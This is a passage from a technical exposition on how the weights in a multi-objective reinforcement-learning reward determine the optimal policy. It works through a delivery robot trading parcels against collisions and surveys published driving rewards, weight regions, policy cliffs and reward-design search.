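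The other explanation is that 25 was never her real rate. She probably arrived at it by picturing a single collision next to a pile of undelivered parcels, not six collisions in a five-shift week. Her horror is evidence about her values too. If a colleague offered her the actual trade, 30 fewer parcels a shift for 1.05 fewer collisions, and she accepted at once, then a collision would be worth more than 28.6 parcels to her. An error of four parcels is small for a number reached by introspection, but it leaves the robot with eight times as many collisions as the slow way would have.

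So her answer to the colleague's offer settles the matter, and the colleague can make that offer only because the return vectors are known. If she accepts, she should correct c. Knox and colleagues consider it legitimate to revise a reward when the designer has seen learned behaviour, understands better what she wants, and changes the reward only to match. But she might keep raising c until the collisions stop, without considering how many deliveries she gives up. At c = 100 the robot takes the detour and delivers 20 parcels. She may like the result, but this weight makes one collision as bad as 100 lost parcels, which she may not believe. If the warehouse changes, the robot will still trade parcels against collisions at that rate.

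### The rates in published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues' review shows what exchange rates researchers wrote down. It covers 19 publications from 2017 to 2020, so it is now a historical document. These include every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that the reviewers could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and some from venues that specialise in driving. The reviewers studied ten of them closely. Only one fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a run, so the reviewers asked the other nine papers' authors for the details.

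The reviewers applied eight sanity checks. Four detect definite faults: shaping terms not guaranteed to be harmless, a preference for a trip that everyone would call worse, too high a tolerance for risk, and loopholes that an agent can learn to exploit. The other four detect warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, a reward tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description. Eight of the ten papers they studied closely had shaping terms, and none of the eight explicitly separated them from the true reward. The reviewers found no catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because the papers' authors had noticed them and removed them by tuning the reward.

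To measure tolerance for risk, they compared three trips: one that ends in a crash halfway, one in which the car stays parked, and one that succeeds. They then calculated the chance of success p at which a reward scores driving and staying parked equally:

return when parked = p × return for success + (1 − p) × return for a crash.

One reward function for crossing an intersection gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. A successful crossing takes 4 seconds and earns 0.8, a crash halfway earns −10.1, and staying parked until the 20-second limit earns −1. Driving and staying parked have equal expected reward when the probability of a successful crossing is p = 0.835, so driving earns more on average even if the car crashes on 16% of its attempts. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so this reward makes one collision every 0.11 km acceptable.

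That figure depends on the time penalty as well as the collision penalty. Without a penalty for staying parked, the acceptable risk would be about 7%. The tiny time penalty adds up over 100 steps of waiting and more than doubles the acceptable risk.

The strictest of the rewards, written for driving through a crowd, allows one collision every 1.02 km. (The paper prints a return of −515.71 for the crash, but the terms it lists add up to about −2,342, and its final result matches that sum.) The reviewers' comparison is with drunk teenage drivers, who crash only about once every 2,000 km, estimated by multiplying the ordinary crash rate for their age by 37.

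No such rate exists for the seven rewards that favour a crash over staying parked. The table lists three of them below the two stricter rewards.

| Task | Penalty for a collision | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Driving round a roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
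| City driving, progress reward | up to 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, speed reward | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |

The collision penalty is 10 at both the intersection and the roundabout. At the intersection it outweighs everything else in the reward. On the roundabout, the car earns up to 5 for its speed ten times a second, so a collision cancels the reward from about a fifth of a second of good driving. In the last row, a penalty ten times larger makes even less difference, because driving at 60 km/h earns 600 a second. In the fourth row, the car earns 1 per metre and damage runs from 0 to 1, so wrecking the car lowers the reward as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. The same weight would be substantial if damage were measured on a scale that ran into the millions.

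These returns are estimates, because the reviewers had to assume speeds and route lengths (often 1 km) for several of the papers and left out discounting. They expected other reasonable assumptions to change the numbers but not the overall conclusion, which is plausible when crashing scores hundreds of points more than staying parked.

These researchers probably used weights as settings, since it is hard to believe that any of them thought a wrecked car was worth a fraction of a millimetre. Eight author teams told the reviewers how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at what it did, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. A weight chosen this way reflects a particular learning algorithm, simulator and length of training. Knox and colleagues worry that it may work badly when any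 of these changes, and later studies of trial-and-error design have taken up this question. Readers can also learn very little from such a weight about how bad the researchers thought a collision was.

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues still found that a hand-chosen collision penalty is often hard to interpret and depends heavily on the size of the other rewards and penalties. Nine of the publications they covered left passenger comfort out of the reward.

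Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. Governments already put prices on some of the outcomes that are hardest to value. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death was worth $11.60. Money would give the robot's designer an exchange rate she could defend to other people. But if a delivery earned $4 and an average collision cost $100 in injuries and repairs, her rate would again be 25 parcels per collision, and the robot would still take the fast way.

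## How the optimal policy changes as the weights change

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot raises c and retrains the robot at each value. From c = 1 to c = 28, the robot always takes the fast way, delivering 60 parcels and having 1.2 collisions a shift. At c = 29 it switches to the slow way, which halves its deliveries and cuts its collisions by seven eighths. Its behaviour then stays the same until c passes 66.

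The reason is that the weighted return of each way of working is a straight line in c:

- fast: 60 − 1.2c
- slow: 30 − 0.15c
- detour: 20

The optimal way is the one whose line is highest. The fast and slow lines cross at c ≈ 28.6, where 30 = 1.05c. The slow and detour lines cross at c ≈ 66.7, where 10 = 0.15c.

| c | Optimal way | Weighted return | Parcels | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | 58.8 | 60 | 1.2 |
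| 28 | Fast | 26.4 | 60 | 1.2 |
| 29 | Slow | 25.65 | 30 | 0.15 |
| 66 | Slow | 20.1 | 30 | 0.15 |
| 67 | Detour | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A designer who watched only the weighted return would miss the switches in policy. The return falls by more than half as c rises from 1 to 28, although the robot's behavior stays the same, but it falls by only 0.75 as c rises from 28 to 29, when deliveries halve.

Each threshold is the number of parcels given up per collision prevented when the robot switches from one policy to the next. The first, 28.6 parcels per collision, is the trade that the designer's colleague offered her. Switching to the detour gives up another 10 parcels to prevent the last 0.15 collisions, or 66.7 parcels per collision. The robot makes each switch once c exceeds the threshold for it. The designer chooses c, but the thresholds depend on the building, the people walking in it and how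 well the robot brakes.

### Why the best return is continuous and the policy is not

The same holds for any number of objectives. Each policy's weighted return is linear in the weights, and the best weighted return is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy picks the same action whenever it is in a given state, and there are only finitely many such policies. The maximum is therefore made of flat pieces, as Roijers and colleagues describe. It is also convex, so a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves both properties for every starting state.

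The best achievable return is a convex function of the weights. The policy that is best for the weights halfway between two sets has a return there equal to the average of its returns under the two sets. Under each set, it can do no better than the best policy for that set. So the best return at the halfway weights is at most the average of the best returns under the two sets.

The best weighted return is also continuous in the weights, because two policies have equal weighted returns at the point where one overtakes the other. *Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions* (2019) uses this to estimate returns at untried weights from nearby ones. But equal weighted returns can come from very different return vectors. At c ≈ 28.6, the fast way and the slow way both score about 25.7, with 60 and 30 parcels respectively. Any mixture of the two scores the same, so the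 halfway result of 45 parcels and 0.675 collisions is optimal only at this value of c, and even there it is no better than either way alone.

The set of weights for which one policy is optimal is called its weight region. A policy π is optimal when its weighted return is at least that of every rival π′:

w · V(π) ≥ w · V(π′) for every π′.

Each of these inequalities restricts the weights to one side of a flat boundary. The region contains the weights that satisfy all of them, so it is convex. With two objectives, the region is an interval, so a policy that stops being optimal as c rises never becomes optimal again at a higher c.

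The number of regions can be large. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, found the exact boundaries and crossed them to move from region to region. They counted the policies in randomly generated problems with five actions. With 16 states and two reward dimensions, an average of about 30 policies were optimal for some reward. With 64 states, the average was about 1,250 for three dimensions and 10,700 for four. The robot's three big steps are therefore partly due to its having only three ways of working. In a larger problem, crossing a boundary may change the action in one obscure state, and the designer may see many small steps that look like gradual change.

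However, changing the policy in one state can have a large effect. If the robot's three routes all begin at the same junction, its policy changes in a single state at c ≈ 28.6, and its deliveries halve.

### What raising a weight guarantees

Turning up a weight does come with one guarantee. If the other weights stay fixed, the optimal policy's return on that objective never falls. Let π be optimal for weights w and π′ for weights w′, where w′ differs from w only in a larger weight on objective i. Since each policy is optimal for its own weights,

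w · V(π) ≥ w · V(π′) and w′ · V(π′) ≥ w′ · V(π).

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)(Vᵢ(π′) − Vᵢ(π)) ≥ 0. The first factor is positive, so Vᵢ(π′) ≥ Vᵢ(π).

For the robot, this means that raising c can never increase the average number of collisions. But we can't infer from this whether collisions will fall, by how much, or at which value of c. A designer at c = 20 knows that the next change will improve safety. To learn that it happens at c = 28.6 and means 30 fewer parcels, she needs the return vector of the slow way.

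*An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) proves that when weight shifts between two objectives, the one that gains weight can only improve or stay the same, and the one that loses weight can only get worse or stay the same. With three or more objectives, when one gains weight, the weighted total of the others can only get worse or stay the same, but any one of them can improve or get worse.

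Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 0.1 for each unit of battery charge, and the robot uses 50 units a shift on the fast way, 20 on the slow way and 40 on the longer detour. The totals become 55 − 1.2c, 28 − 0.15c and 16. As c rises, charge use drops from 50 to 20 at the first switch, then rises to 40 at the second. The switches also move, to c ≈ 25.7 and c = 80, even though the parcel and collision terms are unchanged.

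If the weights must add up to 1, raising one means lowering others, and the guarantee may no longer hold if the whole reduction comes from one other weight. Suppose two policies have return vectors (5, 5, 0) and (4, 0, 6). Under weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, they score 3.5 and 3.0, so the first is optimal. Moving 0.2 from the second weight to the first gives weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The scores become 3.5 and 3.8, so the second policy is now optimal, and the agent's return on the first objective falls from 5 to 4 even though its weight rose. Shrinking all the other weights in proportion avoids this, because it has the same effect on the optimal policy as raising one weight and leaving the rest alone.

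The guarantee also assumes that the learning algorithm finds optimal policies. If each trained policy may fall short of the best weighted return by up to ε, the same two inequalities allow the return on objective i to fall by as much as 2ε divided by the increase in the weight. With ε = 0.5, raising c by 1 could lead to one more collision a shift, while raising it by 20 could add at most 0.05. This makes a useful check on training. If the designer raises c a good deal and average collisions go up by more than she can put down to chance, at least one of her two training runs has stopped well short of the optimum. (She should measure collisions the way the training does, with the same discounting.)

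### Maps of the weights in published examples

*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) introduces the problem with a guinea pig in a maze that has four stashes of food. The animal can eat from only one stash on each run. The amounts of hay and carrot, in that order, are (1, 0) at location 1, (0, 1) at location 2, (0.6, 0.6) at location 3 and (0.7, 0.4) at location 4. If hay has weight w and carrot has weight 1 − w, the four locations score w, 1 − w, 0.6 and 0.4 + 0.3w.

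The guinea pig should go to location 2 when w is below 0.4, to location 3 when w is between 0.4 and 0.6, and to location 1 when w is above 0.6. Guinea pigs with w = 0.41 and w = 0.59 therefore eat the same meal, even though their tastes differ noticeably. At w = 0.61, the best choice changes to location 1, where the guinea pig eats no carrot.

The guinea pig never goes to location 4, whatever the weights, even though none of the other three locations Pareto-dominates it. Location 4's score doesn't reach 0.6 until w is two thirds, where location 1 scores 0.67. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some weights if the attainable return vectors form a convex shape with flat sides, but the return vectors of four separate stashes do not form such a shape.

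Their larger example resembles a strategy game. An agent leaves its home square to fetch two resources from a grid that also contains two enemy squares. Each time it steps on an enemy square it has a 10% chance of an attack, which brings a penalty of 1 and sends it home with nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. Barrett and Narayanan found six policies that are optimal for some non-negative weights:

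| What the agent fetches | Enemy squares on its route |
|---|---|
| First resource | Crosses one of them both ways |
| First resource | Crosses one of them once |
| First resource | None |
| Second resource | None |
| Both | Crosses both |
| Both | Avoids one, crosses the other |

Changing the weight on attacks can change the agent's risk only in steps. An agent fetching only the first resource has a 19% risk of attack per trip if it crosses the enemy square both ways, 10% if it crosses once, and none if it goes round. A heavier penalty can move the agent to a safer route, but it cannot produce a 15% risk. It may also change what the agent fetches, which the person setting the weight may not have intended.

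The regions can differ greatly in size. *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé, 2014) studies a submarine that looks for treasure on a grid of 10 by 11 squares. The two objectives are treasure and time, and the more valuable of the ten treasures are further away. The treasure values are set so that the best route to each treasure is optimal for some weights, so the example has none of the unreachable policies in the guinea pig's maze.

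When they swept through the weights, each policy was optimal over a clearly separated interval, as the theory predicts, but one policy's interval covered a large part of the range. A search that tried random weights had found on average only 8 of the 10 policies after 1,000 attempts, each of which required solving the problem again. Their own search starts from the extreme weights and repeatedly splits the space between points whose optimal policies differ. It can skip the other splits because a policy that is optimal at two points is also optimal everywhere on the line between them. This search found all 10 policies in fewer than 100 attempts.

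They then added a third objective, a penalty for water pressure that grows with depth. There were still ten Pareto-optimal policies, but one was now optimal in 95% of the weight space. The researchers tried every combination of weights in steps of 0.001, about half a million in total, and found only 7 of the 10. Their splitting search found the other three, but it took many more attempts than with two objectives.

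A designer tuning this submarine's weights by hand would probably conclude that they have no effect, because nearly all the weights she tried would fall in the large region where the optimal policy stays the same. If she did leave that region, a tiny further adjustment could skip past several policies at once. Van Moffaert and colleagues conclude that neither intuition nor an even spread of weights is a good way to find the desired trade-off.

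However, the 95% figure needs care because the size of a region depends on the units of the objectives, as it did for the schizophrenia drugs. The robot example shows how large this effect can be. If the robot's two weights add up to 1 and u is the weight on collisions, then c = u / (1 − u), and the regions are as follows.

| Optimal way | Values of u, counting single parcels | Share of range | Values of u, counting batches of 40 | Share of range |
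|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 to 0.966 | 96.6% | 0 to 0.417 | 41.7% |
| Slow | 0.966 to 0.985 | 1.9% | 0.417 to 0.625 | 20.8% |
| Detour | 0.985 to 1 | 1.5% | 0.625 to 1 | 37.5% |

The two sides of the table describe the same robot and warehouse but count parcels in different units. Suppose a designer tries u = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If she counts single parcels, she gets the fast way for the first ten values. At u = 1 deliveries are worth nothing, so standing still is an optimal policy, and she never finds the slow way. If she counts parcels in batches of 40, she finds the fast way, the slow way and standing still with the same eleven values.

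Better units might therefore have made the submarine's regions more even. But choosing them well requires knowing roughly what the policies achieve, and rescaling three objectives allows only two useful adjustments, and there are ten regions to fit. Rescaling isn't needed in another of Van Moffaert and colleagues' tests, where an agent collects gold, gems, both or neither, and the four regions are all large. Searching with random weights still took more than 50 attempts on average to find all four policies, compared with 5 for the splitting search.

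In the experiments, learning had not always converged near the borders, so the algorithm sometimes assigned a combination of weights to the wrong policy. Mistakes are most likely there because policies on either side of a border have almost the same weighted return, so choosing the better one improves the return very little.

### The policy cliff

How much the weights can change before the optimal policy changes depends on the action gap, the difference in value between the best action in a state and the next best. If the gap is positive in every state of a finite problem, a small enough change in the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) proves this kind of stability for problems that vary with a parameter. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that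 when the action values shift slightly, the best action can change only in states with small gaps.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, examines what happens when the gap is zero, with language models in mind. The analysis assumes a discount factor γ below 1, compact sets of states and actions, and rewards and transitions that vary continuously across them. Finite problems always meet the last two conditions. Xu first recalls the standard result that if the reward changes by at most δ at every step, the optimal action values change by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ when γ = 0.99.

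The optimal policy, however, can jump when two actions tie in some state. It varies continuously as long as every state has a single best action under the given reward and all rewards close to it. Xu's proof raises the value of one tied action by a small amount ε, then works backwards to find a reward function that produces those values. This reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, which is less than 2ε, but makes that action the only optimal one in its state, however small ε is. Choosing at random between tied actions doesn't prevent the jump, because an agent that picks each of two tied actions half the time would pick one of them all the time after an arbitrarily small change in the reward that breaks the tie.

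This proves that cliffs exist, but it applies only partly to weights, because Xu lets the reward change in any direction, whereas a designer adjusting weights can move it in only a few. For example, changing c never breaks the tie between the two versions of the slow way, one of which leaves parcels in front of a fire door. In the part of the paper on several rewards, Xu holds the weights fixed and perturbs the reward functions. The result covers a change of weights only insofar as it changes the combined reward, and such a change causes a jump only where it separates policies with different return vectors.

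How often a designer will choose weights near an abrupt change in policy is a separate question. Borders between regions have no width, so weights chosen at random almost never land exactly on one. Xu argues that ties are common in language tasks because many different answers earn the same reward, for instance when only the final result of a calculation counts. That seems right, but many of those ties are between interchangeable wordings. The theorem shows that the agent's action changes abruptly, but not whether the change would matter to anyone.

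Xu's experimental evidence is suggestive at best. In the most direct test, Xu trained a large model that handles text and images, using separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality. For a second model, Xu only modified the safety reward model slightly, and for a third, only removed about 200 prompts that people had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. Both differed substantially from the first on safety and values benchmarks. But Xu does not say how large the modification was, and describes only one model for each condition. Some of the difference could also come from random variation in training, which Xu notes makes repeated runs drift apart and which the paper's theory does not model.

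Xu also reinterprets other researchers' results, including one in which Aggarwal and Welleck gave a language model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 for each token (a word or piece of a word) by which its reasoning missed a requested length. The model learned to control its length well. Xu treats the penalty as a tie-breaker that selects among equally correct policies. But the penalty adds up over many tokens, and a correct answer whose reasoning misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, nearly a third of its reward. The result therefore isn't clear evidence that a small change in reward had a large effect.

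### Do the jumps survive in practice?

The optimal policy changes abruptly partly because the robot has only a few policies to choose from. Suppose instead that it could drive at any speed v up to 1, where 1 is the fast way and ½ is the slow way, and that the chance of a collision on each trip is 0.02v², which matches the earlier values of 0.02 at full speed and 0.005 at half speed. In a shift, the robot makes 60v trips and has 1.2v³ collisions on average, so its weighted return is 60v − 1.2cv³. The best speed is 1 until c reaches about 16.7, then falls continuously as √(16.7/c).

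Because the robot can drive at any speed, deliveries no longer jump at c = 28.6. They fall from 46.3 at c = 28 to 45.5 at c = 29, and continue falling smoothly to 30 at c ≈ 66.7, where the robot drives at half speed. At that point the detour, which delivers 20 parcels without collisions, becomes the better option. The robot still switches to it abruptly because there is no intermediate route.

This agrees with Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), who in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* describe the general relationship between rewards and optimal policies as "piece-wise continuous with sparse discontinuities". Their simplest example is an agent whose reward is a number c times its position. It should go right for any positive c and left for any negative c, so the optimal policy changes only when c changes sign. They acknowledge that worse cases can be contrived but say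 they don't encounter them in practice.

Entropy regularisation smooths the jumps. The designer adds a bonus for unpredictability, multiplied by a number α called the temperature. The optimal policy then chooses every action with a positive probability proportional to e^(v/α), where v is the action's value. For example, the robot could use this rule to pick one way of working at the start of each shift.

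| Temperature α | Average parcels at c = 28 | Average parcels at c = 29 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 60 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 59.9 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 49.3 | 41.6 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 39.1 |

At α = 0.1 the cliff is effectively still there. At α = 10 it is gone, but the robot regularly uses all three ways and takes the detour on more than a fifth of its shifts at either value of c. It also no longer responds fully to large penalties. At c = 100 the detour is the best choice, but the robot still takes the slow way on 38% of shifts, which causes some collisions.

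Xu proves a general bound for this method. If every reward changes by at most δ, the probabilities of the actions in any state shift by at most δ / (2α(1 − γ)) in total. The policy therefore changes continuously with the rewards, but the bound can be loose. With γ = 0.99 and α = 1, a change of 0.02 in the reward allows a shift of 1, which means a completely different choice. Xu acknowledges that the agent gives up some reward in exchange for stability. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) deals with the weights directly and proves that the action values in each round of its regularised algorithm vary continuously with them.

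Neural networks can also unintentionally smooth the map from weights to policies. Similar weights often have optimal policies with some structure in common, as *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) observes, so it makes sense to train one network that takes the weights as an input. But a network's output tends to vary smoothly with its inputs, which makes it harder to learn optimal policies that change abruptly with the weights. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation problems, includes some in which neighbouring Pareto-optimal results are far apart. Networks trained on these had more variable results and found worse trade-offs than those trained on a comparable smooth problem.

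A compromise between two good policies can be worse than either. In one of the benchmark's examples, an objective gives no reward until the agent has produced more than five units, so the sensible choices are to produce well over five or none. An agent that moves gradually from one to the other as the weight changes may produce three or four, using up resources for no reward from that objective.

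A learner may also fail to respond to the weights at all. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent controlled a simulated mining cart while the weights changed frequently. One type of deep learner settled on a single policy regardless of the weights, while a network that received the weights as an input came close to the optimum for all of them. To a designer adjusting c, the first learner would look just like a robot whose optimal policy stays the same over a wide range of weights, even though a different policy might have been far better for the first learner.

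Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) varied a weight on harder problems in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. They used two modern algorithms to train four simulated machines, from a pole balanced on a cart to a humanoid, with a reward that combined success at the task with the number of safety constraints satisfied. As they moved weight towards the constraints, the agents quickly began to respect them, but too much weight there quickly ruined performance on the task. These machines choose from a continuous range of forces, so their behaviour could have shifted gradually, like that of the robot with adjustable speed. But each result is an average over five training runs, so a gradual change in the average could also come from runs that each jump at a slightly different weight.

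## Why performance cannot be predicted without solving the problem

Doubling c from 14 to 28 does not change how the delivery robot works, but doubling it again to 56 halves its deliveries. Hayes and colleagues similarly warn that a power plant operator who wants twice the average output may not get it by doubling the weight on output, because outcomes need not be proportional to weights. They conclude that engineers who write a reward in advance are guessing at its effect on the policy.

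The argument that they can't do better than guess runs as follows.

1. Task performance belongs to a policy. Parcels and collisions happen while the robot drives, so a set of weights has no performance of its own.
2. Weights pick out a policy only by comparison, as the one with the highest weighted return of all those available.
3. Which policy that is depends on the environment as well as on the weights.
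4. So the designer knows the performance that her weights lead to only once she knows the optimal policy.

A weighted sum of objectives always has an optimal policy in a problem with finitely many states and actions, whereas Rodriguez-Soto (2026) shows in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that some non-linear utility functions have none even in finite problems. But a weighted sum can have several optimal policies, and they may perform differently. For example, when c is between 29 and 66, the slow way is optimal whether or not it leaves parcels in front of a fire door. Even the complete solution then leaves the designer uncertain about performance, so she has to look at the particular policy that the learning algorithm returned.

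### The same weights in another warehouse

Suppose somebody opens a gate behind the warehouse, and the detour now takes 2 steps instead of 3. The robot can make 30 trips a shift that way, still without collisions. At c = 26 the weighted returns are:

| Way of working | Original warehouse | With the gate open |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Slow | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Detour | 20 | 30 |

The optimal robot takes the fast way when the gate is shut, delivering 60 parcels with 1.2 collisions a shift, and takes the detour when the gate is open, delivering 30 parcels with no collisions. The slow way is never optimal in the second warehouse because the detour delivers just as many parcels more safely, so the robot switches directly from the fast way to the detour at c = 25, where the two routes score the same (60 − 1.2c = 30).

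The reward function is the same in both buildings, so the designer could not predict the robot's behaviour from c = 26 alone. Records of the robot's past shifts wouldn't help either, because at c = 26 it had been taking the fast route, and the gate changed only a route it never used.

*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) measures this dependence in an extreme case, where every possible environment is equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal then provides n log m bits of information about the environment, for n states and m actions. With 64 states and 5 actions, that is about 149 bits. Conversely, someone who knows nothing about the environment has no reason to think one policy is more likely to be optimal than another. Real designers know much more. The robot's designer knows that walls stay put and that people get in the way, which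 rules out most imaginable warehouses but not the one with the open gate.

### Choosing weights as a two-level problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the designer's task a general form. There is a measure of how well the agent does, which they call fitness, and there is a separate reward function that the agent learns from. The designer wants the reward function whose agent achieves the highest fitness. If she has already fixed the basis functions and only the weights are open, this becomes

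choose w to maximise J(π_w), where π_w is the policy that maximises w · V(π).

Here J is task performance. The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the outer problem is a search over weights, where each candidate creates a new inner problem. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) explains that the search for policies has to be nested inside the search for rewards because a policy is good or bad only relative to some reward. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) uses the same structure for state-dependent weights on a shaping term, and judges the weights by the true reward of the policy they produce. In principle, an agent could be trained on every candidate reward and the best one kept, but *ORSO* (2024) rules this out as computationally prohibitive.

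Singh and colleagues did almost exactly that on a small problem. Their agent lived on a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its fitness was the number of time steps on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking did not itself increase fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. The reward depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so it consisted of four numbers. The researchers tried 3,240 sets of these numbers and simulated lifetimes of 75,000 steps for each.

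The best combination gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither. For a hungry agent, thirst lowered the reward by 0.04. Only a narrow range of penalties around that value beat the best reward that ignored thirst. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but its fitness was lower. A thoughtful person could have guessed that thirst deserved some penalty, but the size of that penalty, 0.04 rather than 0.4, came from the simulations.

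The designer can use J itself as the reward if the agent is unlimited in what it can compute and learn, and Bratman and colleagues report that no other reward will then serve her better. The outer search is useful when the agent has limitations that a different reward can make up for, as in the thirst experiment. It is also needed when the designer can't write J down. The robot's designer can't, because she has to see an outcome to evaluate it. She discovered how much she minded collisions when she saw 1.2 of them a shift.

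Even finding out which way to adjust a weight slightly takes about the same kind of work as finding a policy. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, derived a method for this that splits the effect of a small change in the reward into its effect on the agent's policy and the policy's effect on performance. Their agents choose actions with some randomness, which makes the policy respond gradually enough for small changes to be informative. Calculating the effect on the policy closely resembles planning, since it has to follow the reward change through the future states that the agent considers.

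The nesting also makes it harder to infer what a designer wanted from the weights she chose. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat those weights as evidence of her true preferences. To judge how strong the evidence is, they need to know how well every other set of weights she could have chosen would have performed, and evaluating each set requires solving a planning problem. They had to approximate, for instance by using a finite sample of weights.

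### What an exact prediction would contain

None of this excludes a formula that gives the best weighted return without finding the policy. But if somebody had such a formula, and it was exact from every state, they could use it to choose actions by one-step lookahead. For each action, they would add the immediate reward to the predicted best return from the next state, averaged if there are several possible next states, and then take the action with the highest total. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, note that any policy chosen this way is optimal when the predictions are exact.

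Take the original warehouse at c = 50, at the start of a shift:

| First trip | Average reward for the trip | Steps left | Best return from there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 59 | 22 | 22 |
| Slow | 0.75 | 58 | 21.75 | 22.5 |
| Detour | 1 | 57 | 21.25 | 22.25 |

With 59 or 57 steps left, the best plan is one detour and slow trips for the rest. The slow way has the highest total, so the robot should start with it. The forecaster obtains the whole optimal policy by repeating this calculation after every trip. She needs the transition probabilities to do this, unless her formula directly predicts the return of each action, in which case she picks the action with the largest return.

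A method that exactly predicts the best return from every state therefore solves the problem, apart from a little arithmetic. Only this part of the argument amounts to a proof. It applies only to exact predictions that cover every state, and it doesn't show that solving the problem is hard.

Rough predictions can be good enough to act on. Singh and Yee proved that if every prediction is within e of the true value, the lookahead policy loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ) compared with the optimum. For e = 0.1, this bound is 1.8 when γ = 0.9 and 19.8 when γ = 0.99, so the guarantee weakens as future rewards count for more. Nobody can calculate e without the optimal values, but one-step lookahead from every state gives a bound on it. If replacing each prediction with the lookahead result changes none of them by more than δ, then e is at most δ/(1 − γ).

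An accurate forecast of the weighted return may still predict task performance poorly, because near c = 28.6 the fast way and the slow way have almost the same return. Singh and Yee caution that a policy can lose little return and still be far from success. For example, if the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away and γ = 0.9, reaching the goal adds only about 0.005 to the return from the start, so a policy that never reaches it loses almost no return.

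A prediction for a single starting state also gives less information than a solution. If an oracle gave the designer only the best return for a whole shift at c = 50, which is 22.5, she could not work out what the robot does. That return is consistent with 30 parcels and 0.15 collisions, or with 40 parcels and 0.35 collisions. She could learn more if the oracle also covered altered warehouses. The best return is still 22.5 with the fast way closed but drops to 20 with the slow way closed, so the best policy must use the slow way. In any finite problem, she could remove actions one at a time, restoring an action only if the best return drops without it, until each state had one action left. Those actions would form an optimal policy. An oracle that is exact for only one starting state is therefore also as good as a solver if it covers enough variations of the problem.

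Some problems, like that of the robot that could drive at any speed, are simple enough to solve without training. In these cases the designer knows the performance in advance because she can derive the optimal policy from the structure of the problem.

### What solved weights reveal about unsolved ones

A designer who has solved the problem for a few weights has some information about the others. Suppose she has trained the robot to an optimal policy at c = 20, with a return of 36, and at c = 80, with a return of 20, and wants to predict its return at c = 50.

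The best return is a convex function of c, so at the halfway point it can't exceed 28, the average of 36 and 20. It can't be below 20 either, because the detour she already has scores 20 at every c. These limits give her a reasonable estimate of the true value, 22.5, without further training.

The estimate narrows down parcels and collisions much less. Let P be the number of parcels and C the average number of collisions under the unknown policy. This policy can't beat the known optimal policies at the weights they are optimal for, so P − 20C is at most 36 and P − 80C is at most 20. It must also do at least as well as the detour at c = 50, so P − 50C is at least 20. These conditions allow from 20 to about 47 parcels and from 0 to 0.53 collisions. She can be sure that collisions will fall by more than half compared with the fast way, but she can't tell whether the robot will deliver 20 parcels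 or 40, which is probably what her manager will ask.

She could learn more from exact values at two neighbouring weights. The best return is 22.5 at c = 50 and 22.35 at c = 51. Raising c by 1 reduces the return by the number of collisions, so the robot must average 0.15 collisions and deliver 22.5 + 50 × 0.15 = 30 parcels. The best return and its slope together therefore give the whole return vector. Sorg and colleagues state that this slope exists at almost all weights, the exceptions being points where several policies are optimal. For example, the slope changes abruptly from −1.2 to −0.15 at c ≈ 28.6.

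This only works if the forecasts are very accurate. If the forecast at c = 50 is 0.1 too high and the one at c = 51 is 0.1 too low, she will infer 0.35 collisions and 40 parcels. Using values of c that are further apart would reduce the error, but then she has to know that the policy doesn't change between them.

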